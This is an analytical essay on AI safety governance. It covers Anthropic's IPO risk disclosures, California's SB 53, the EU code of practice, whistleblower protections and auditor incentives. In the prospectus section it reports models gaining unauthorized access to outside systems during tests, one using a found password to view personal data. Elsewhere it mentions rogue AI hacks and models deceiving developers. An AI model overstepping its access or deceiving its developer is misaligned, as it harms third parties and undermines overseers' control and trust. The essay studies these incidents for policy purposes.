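Insurance could help because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company first. But Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer covers that risk, none has a reason to inspect the developer for it. Liability for damages is a limited deterrent for a similar reason, since a bankrupt developer can't pay its victims in full and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

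Reputation gives a developer another reason to be careful, but its reputation depends partly on what other developers do. Anthropic warns in its filing that an incident involving another company's model could hurt Anthropic too (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A company that pays for its own precautions can therefore still be harmed by its rivals' mistakes, which gives it a reason to support rules that bind all developers.

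A boom also makes some people rich enough to fund evaluators and critics. Anthropic recorded about $2 billion for matching employees' donations, and a small part of that would be a large sum for a nonprofit that tests AI models. But if the money came from Anthropic shareholders, evaluators testing Anthropic's models would depend on donors whose wealth depended on the company.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

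Anthropic's prospectus shows what investors can learn about safety when securities law applies. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus devotes about 69,800 words to risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and viewed someone's personal information. The company also warns that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

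Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills compares it with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. The filing's best-known sentence is a report that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This sentence would be true even if Anthropic's leaders thought the concerns were baseless, and it gives no probability, although chief executive Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%.

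Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, shareholders can sue a company that overstates its safety, even unintentionally, but they will rarely have a case against one that overstates its dangers. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to add warnings and remove promises. A long list of dangers is useful information, but it is poor evidence that the company manages them well.

The law makes it risky for a company to leave incidents out of what it tells investors. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. For example, a developer whose models had broken into other companies' systems could not safely warn only that they might do so. A public offering can therefore give outsiders information about incidents that private funding rounds do not.

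Shareholders' ability to sue is also narrower than it looks. Damages under Section 11 are based on how far the shares fall below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If someone exposed a false safety statement and the price fell to $90, buyers would recover nothing under Section 11. They could sue under Rule 10b-5 instead, but would have to prove intent or recklessness. Either way, damages would compensate shareholders, not the people the model had harmed.

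The State of AI points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome for an investor is financial. For a similar reason, share prices are a poor measure of extinction risk. Suppose a share costs $83 and will be worth $100 if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, both the share and the $83 will be worthless, so a purely financial investor should buy whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 25%. We therefore can't infer from strong demand for the shares whether investors think extinction is likely. The price should be more sensitive to smaller disasters that would ruin the company without making money worthless.

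In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus counts harms only when they could become costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. The proposal has some legal basis, because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must regularly report how it has served the people its conduct affects. But Delaware doesn't require an independent check of that report, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the company's duty to balance profit against the public benefit.

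Chakravorti also notes that Anthropic lists its public statements about AI risk as a legal danger because opponents may use them in court. The threat of liability can therefore discourage companies from speaking candidly about risks, as well as from lying.

Shareholders who learned of poor safety practices might still be unable to change them. Anthropic warns that its governance may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The same arrangement could protect safety work from shareholders who want faster growth. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust, and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The protection therefore depends heavily on the founders.

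AI companies' safety promises are also hard to enforce. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A shareholder who bought because of Amodei's remark would have trouble proving that it was false when he made it.

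### California's ban on false safety statements

California has made some false safety statements illegal whether or not they mislead investors. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model.

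The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack conducted without human oversight. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

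Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, for at most $1 million per violation. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law's definition of damage also excludes losses in share value, so a collapse in a developer's share price could not count as a catastrophe.

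A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. The good-faith exception should reassure honest speakers, and large developers must still publish their frameworks and assessments. But the law can't force executives to speculate publicly about dangers their company hasn't formally assessed.

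The law also requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents: harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

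Defenders of disclosure see it as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so governments should start by requiring transparency. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government verify their claims. Ziosi acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen the evaluation system that verification depends on.

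### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

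Companies that signed the safety chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find any after a proper search. These requirements are closer to verification than California's law, under which developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any.

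Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers up to 3% of their global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. But developers send their full model reports to the AI Office, not the public, so customers and investors benefit mainly if officials read the reports critically and act on what they find.

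### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can see what a developer leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities or responsible people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across falsified test results might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily of dangerous conduct that is legal. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late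 amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

Securities law gives employees a stronger incentive to report false safety claims than SB 53 does. If a tip about misleading statements to investors leads to more than $1 million in penalties, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects. An employee who proves that a developer lied to shareholders about its safety tests could therefore receive a large award, but SB 53 offers no reward for proving that it lied only to the public.

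### Who should pay the auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions where necessary.

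These rules address some of the conflicts that weakened company audits around 2000, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

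Illinois could try something similar, because its law already lets the state charge developers for the cost of running the system. But the state would have to hire or assign the auditors itself, and a model's dangers are much harder to measure than smoke.

In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade group NetChoice opposed the bill partly because nobody has agreed on how to audit the safety of frontier models or who is qualified to do it. NetChoice calls compliance impossible, which seems too strong, since an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported incidents on time. But NetChoice is right that a compliance audit can't establish that a model is safe, because a developer could perfectly follow a weak framework.

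Experts are also scarce and often move between developers and the organizations that scrutinize them. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports. They may all do excellent work, but an auditor who hopes to be hired by a client is tempted to go easy on it, just as an auditor who wants to keep its business is.

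Investors could pay for an audit themselves. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog proposes that the SEC publish non-binding guidance on reasonable due diligence, possibly with a code that the venture industry helps write. Under such a code, the lead investor could state which safety evidence it examined, and all investors in the round could share the cost of specialists. This would reduce free-riding, but investors would still have little reason to look for harm that falls entirely on others.

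### When disclosure rewards better-looking reports

In Povel and colleagues' model, more informative reports can increase fraud because people trust good ones more. That could happen with safety reports only if someone rewards a good report. If investors ignore safety when deciding what to fund, a developer gains nothing from deceiving them about it. The risk of fraud is greater with customers and officials who start to require a good safety report before they buy.

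Suppose a favorable safety report raises a developer's chance of winning a contract by 10 percentage points, and the contract would bring $200 million in profit. A false report is then worth $20 million on average. If the developer has a 25% chance of getting caught, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would cost it $250,000 on average, far too little to deter a false report. A fine of $138 million would cost $34.5 million on average and could deter one. Lost customers and angry employees would add to the expected cost under either fine.

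The kind of disclosure also matters. A developer can easily polish its own description of how well it manages risk, and a stricter format may only show it what a good description looks like. A dated test log that an auditor can compare with the computer records is harder to fake, as is a result obtained by outside testers. Rules that require this kind of evidence make false reports harder to produce and honest ones more valuable, so they are much less likely to increase deception.
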